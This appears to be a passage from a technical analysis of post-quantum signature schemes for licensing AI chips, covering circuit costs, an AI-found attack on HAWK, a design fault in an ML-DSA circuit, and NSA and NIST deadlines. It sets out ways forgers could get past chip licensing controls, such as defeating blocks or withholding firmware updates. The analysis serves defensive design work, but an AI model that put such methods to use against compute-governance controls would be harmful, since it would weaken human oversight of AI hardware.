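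A data center with 10,000 such chips would need 242 gigabytes of ML-DSA-44 signatures for each renewal. At two renewals a day, the average load would be about 6 megabytes a second, which is small for a data center's connection. A courier could carry each renewal's signatures to an air-gapped site on one portable drive. The firmware design needs one signature per license, so switching to ML-DSA-44 adds only about 2 kilobytes to each license.

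The number of signatures limits LMS more than their size does. In Petrie's example of a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, the authority signs about 23,000 licenses a second. At that rate, it would use up all 33.5 million one-time keys in 24 minutes. With the firmware design and 18-day licenses, the keys would last about 20 months.

The authority could use less data and fewer keys by signing many nonces at once, an option that Petrie doesn't discuss. It would arrange the nonces in a tree of hashes and sign only the top hash. Each block would then get the signature and the few hashes it needs to confirm that its nonce is in the tree. With 10,000 blocks, each block would need 14 hashes of 32 bytes, which adds up to 4.5 megabytes for the whole chip. If the authority collected requests from all million chips and signed one tree a minute, the LMS key would last more than 60 years. The blocks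 would need extra circuitry to check the hashes, and honest owners would wait up to a minute longer.

The larger difficulty is fitting the signature check into the block. Petrie's ECDSA circuit has fewer than 9,000 gates, and the whole block has fewer than 40,000 transistors. Storing a complete ML-DSA-44 signature in the block would take 19,360 bits of memory, or about 116,000 transistors at the usual six per bit for fast on-chip memory. ML-DSA's hash function also has to keep 1,600 bits of intermediate results, which take about 8,000 gates in ordinary registers, nearly as many as the whole ECDSA circuit. Adding the verification key and working space for two polynomials brings the total to about 230,000 transistors, not counting any arithmetic circuits. Ten thousand of these blocks would use about 3 percent of the H100's transistors, compared with 0.5 percent for the ECDSA blocks.

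This is only a rough estimate, and a designer could save memory by having the chip's controller send parts of the signature more than once. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete post-quantum circuit that fills 98.5 percent of a mid-range reprogrammable chip. That circuit also signs, stores keys and runs ML-KEM, so one that only checked signatures would be much smaller.

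A chip could use a single ML-DSA circuit to check licenses for every block. That would save most of the space, but a physical attacker would have to defeat only one circuit instead of thousands. LMS fits small blocks better because each block needs little more than a hash circuit, which takes roughly 10,000 gates in compact designs, and can process the signature piece by piece without storing it.

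### Why new signatures call for caution

In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate in NIST's search for additional post-quantum signatures. HAWK might have looked like a good choice for licenses because the smaller of its two main versions had signatures of only 555 bytes, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000 in usage costs. The person working with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices.

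The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before, which halves the size of the problem an attacker needs to solve. For a small version called HAWK-256, the number of operations needed to recover the private key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on July 29. The attack is specific to HAWK, and the larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but a chip with a HAWK key in mask ROM couldn't have switched to a larger one.

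The search that broke HAWK cost as much as four AI chips at the assumed price of $25,000 each. NIST's review process is supposed to find such flaws before anyone relies on a scheme, and it did so with HAWK. A state that found a similar flaw in a licensing scheme already in use would have good reason to keep it secret.

ML-DSA has had far more scrutiny than HAWK, but the quantum attack that Anthropic published on November 30 concerns the same class of lattices. CIRG explains that the attack's advantage grows with the number of coefficients in each polynomial, while ML-DSA fixes that number at 256 and uses more polynomials to reach higher security levels. This is one reason the attack is far too slow to break the standard. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises current users to do nothing for now, but says that cryptographers should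 reassess the key strengths. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the underlying mathematics over the long run but still counts ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

CIRG recommends using the highest security level that each application can support and building systems whose cryptographic schemes can be replaced quickly. For licenses, the first recommendation means using ML-DSA-87, which requires nearly twice as much data as ML-DSA-44. The second rules out relying on a single verification key in mask ROM. The attack doesn't affect LMS or SLH-DSA because they don't use lattices.

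A mathematically sound signature scheme can still be implemented in a faulty circuit. Park and colleagues built their circuit with an AI model that did much of the design work under human review. An early version passed all its known-answer tests, the standard check that a circuit reproduces a fixed set of correct results. The circuit was supposed to discard any signing attempt with a coefficient that was too large, but its memory responded slightly too late, so it sometimes made this decision before checking the last one or two coefficients of a polynomial.

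The tests missed this because the number of attempts depends on the message. The fault appeared only at the fifth attempt for one kind of message, and the fixed examples didn't cover that case. Park and colleagues found it by signing a large variety of random messages and comparing the results with reference software. After the repair, they ran 301,343 signings without an error.

The fault was in signing, and the bad signatures failed verification. In a licensing system, the fault would have locked out honest owners at random. It wouldn't have helped a forger directly, but it might have helped indirectly, because the authority would have published values of z that it should have discarded. A similar fault in a chip's checking circuit would be worse. If the circuit didn't check every coefficient of z, signatures would be easier to forge, and tests that used only genuine licenses would never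 reveal the problem. The authority also couldn't repair the circuits in chips it had already sold, as it could its own signing machine.

### Mixing several kinds of block

Petrie proposes putting several kinds of security block on each chip to guard against unexpected weaknesses. Some could check ECDSA signatures, some could check post-quantum signatures, and others could use secret keys or no cryptography. If the chip runs only when all of the blocks approve, a forger who can compute ECDSA private keys still can't run it with those keys alone.

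How much this helps depends on how many blocks of each kind there are. Suppose 9,000 of a chip's 10,000 blocks check ECDSA and 1,000 check LMS. A forger with a quantum computer can license the 9,000 and has to defeat the other 1,000 physically. If he succeeds with each block 99.9 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, his chance of defeating them all is:

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

An attacker who has to defeat 10,000 blocks has a 1 in 22,000 chance of success. If the blocks were split evenly between two signature methods and he broke one method, he would have only 5,000 blocks left to defeat, and his chance would rise to about 1 in 150. A designer with enough room could avoid this by making every block check both signatures. The attacker would then still have to defeat all 10,000 blocks unless he broke both methods.

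The methods also have to fail independently. ECDSA and RSA would make a poor pair because Shor's algorithm breaks both. ML-DSA and FN-DSA, a planned standard, would also be a poor pair because they use similar lattices. ECDSA and LMS are better matched, since one depends on elliptic curves and the other on hash functions. Using two methods doesn't protect against key theft if the authority keeps the keys for both in one security module. The authority could instead give the keys to different regulators, which would also provide the benefits of quorum signing.

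The drawback of needing every kind of block is that any one of them can stop the chip. Suppose a chip has three kinds, and for each one there is a 5 percent chance that a forger defeats it during the chip's working life, and a 1 percent chance that the authority loses the key or finds a fault that locks the blocks:

chance that a forger defeats all three = 0.05³ ≈ 1 in 8,000

chance that at least one kind locks the chip = 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3 percent

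If these illustrative probabilities applied to a million chips at $25,000 each, the authority would be accepting a 3 percent chance of disabling $25 billion worth of hardware. Petrie recommends backups against lost keys and expects ordinary chip-design methods to catch faults in the blocks, but the fault that Park and colleagues found suggests that the usual tests may not be enough for ML-DSA. If the chip instead accepted a license that satisfied any one kind of block, losing one key would not disable the chip, but a forger could choose whichever method was weakest.

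### Replacing a key after forgery begins

If a thief published the license-signing key, the authority could put a new verification key in future chips, but it couldn't replace the one in the mask ROM of existing chips.

A designer could plan for this by building in several verification keys. The authority could then send a signed order that makes the chip burn a fuse and stop trusting one of the keys, but an owner with forged licenses would not deliver the order.

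A chip could retire keys without the owner's help if it kept a permanent count of its licenses, as in Petrie's variant with 2,000 write-once bits. The block could use one verification key for its first 400 licenses, another for the next 400, and so on, though Petrie doesn't propose this. Each license adds the same fixed allowance, so a forger couldn't run the chip without advancing the count. With daily licenses, a stolen key would stop working on each chip after at most about 13 months of use. The authority could keep the later private keys in a vault until it needed them.

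This schedule works only against theft. The chip contains all five verification keys from the start, so a forger with a quantum computer could calculate the private keys in advance. Storing only a hash of each later key would hide the key, but the authority would have to reveal each key once the chips began to use it.

Replacing a key is easier when it is stored in the firmware. The chip maker releases a firmware version with a new verification key, owners install it and raise the rollback counter, and the authority stops signing with the old key. An owner who ignores the update soon runs out of allowance, unless he can get forged licenses.

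An owner who can get forged licenses has no reason to install the firmware update. His old firmware has a genuine signature from the chip maker, and the counter in his chip still allows it to run, so the chip keeps accepting forged licenses.

The repair still protects every chip whose owner installs it, even if someone later steals the chip, because the counter can't go back down. New chips can leave the factory with the counter already raised. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, the chips that existed when the key leaked would provide half of the total after ten months and about 6 percent after forty. The forger's customers would keep their chips but fall behind, unless they could buy newer chips whose owners had never updated them.

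### Why the firmware key can't wait

In Petrie's firmware design, switching licenses to ML-DSA leaves the same gap as switching them to MACs, because a forger with a quantum computer could still compute the firmware-signing key if it is an ECDSA or RSA key. The chip maker therefore has to change its firmware signatures before the authority changes the license signatures, or at the same time.

The change has to be complete before anyone can compute the old firmware-signing key. A chip that accepts only ECDSA checks the update by its ECDSA signature, so once a forger has computed the old key, the chip can't distinguish the maker's update from the forger's, and an owner who wants the forger's version will install it. The code that checks the firmware may be in permanent memory, in which case no update can make the chip accept a new kind of signature. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has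 warned that firmware may need a quantum-resistant root of trust years before the rest of a system does, according to Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024).

Security blocks are less exposed to this problem, because firmware can't remove their checks. The license signature is more urgent for these blocks, and the designer has to choose it before the factory makes the chip.

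The NSA approves ML-DSA-87 and the hash-based methods LMS and XMSS for signing firmware, and recommends a particular version of LMS. LMS suits firmware because a chip maker signs only a few releases a year and would never run out of one-time keys. For signatures in general, the NSA approves only ML-DSA-87.

### The deadlines and the chip makers

The general deadlines for replacing RSA and elliptic curves would arrive before a licensing system for AI chips was widespread. No government has set a deadline specifically for signatures on AI chip licenses, since no such licenses exist.

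The NSA requires new purchases for national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks, to use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. According to slides by Stern (2026), all equipment on these systems should be capable of quantum resistance by 2030, and the systems should be using it by 2031. Firmware signatures must switch completely to quantum-resistant algorithms by 2030. In an advisory on December 2, 2026, the agency told operators to identify equipment they can't patch, as Otto reported. It also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An AI chip with an ECDSA key in mask ROM would fit that description.

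NIST published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026. The draft would have deprecated only the weaker key sizes of RSA and elliptic curves after 2030. The final version deprecates all key sizes (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026), including the 256-bit curves that Petrie's blocks would probably use. Deprecated methods are still permitted, but users have to accept the risk. NIST will disallow them after 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026).

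Federal agencies have less time for their most important systems. Executive Order 14412 (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 22, 2026, gives them until the end of 2030 to change how those systems agree on encryption keys and until the end of 2031 to change their signatures, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

If licensing hardware reached enough of the world's chips between 2032 and 2034, as Ansari's figures imply, ECDSA would already be deprecated. Chips sold in 2034 and used for five years would depend on it until 2039, four years after NIST disallows it. A designer starting now therefore has little reason to use ECDSA alone, even though it needs the smallest circuits.

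Chip makers have begun to prepare, mostly for reasons unrelated to licensing. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists key revocation among its security features. Revocation lets Nvidia retire a stolen firmware-signing key if the chip already trusts a replacement, but the quoted passage doesn't name the signature method for either key. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have also backed Caliptra, an open design for the circuit that checks a chip's firmware when it starts. Its second version includes hardware for ML-DSA and ML-KEM, but that doesn't show which AI chips contain the design. In October 2026 the American research organization MITRE found that signatures lagged behind across the industry, while products with post-quantum key exchange were already shipping, according to Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*.
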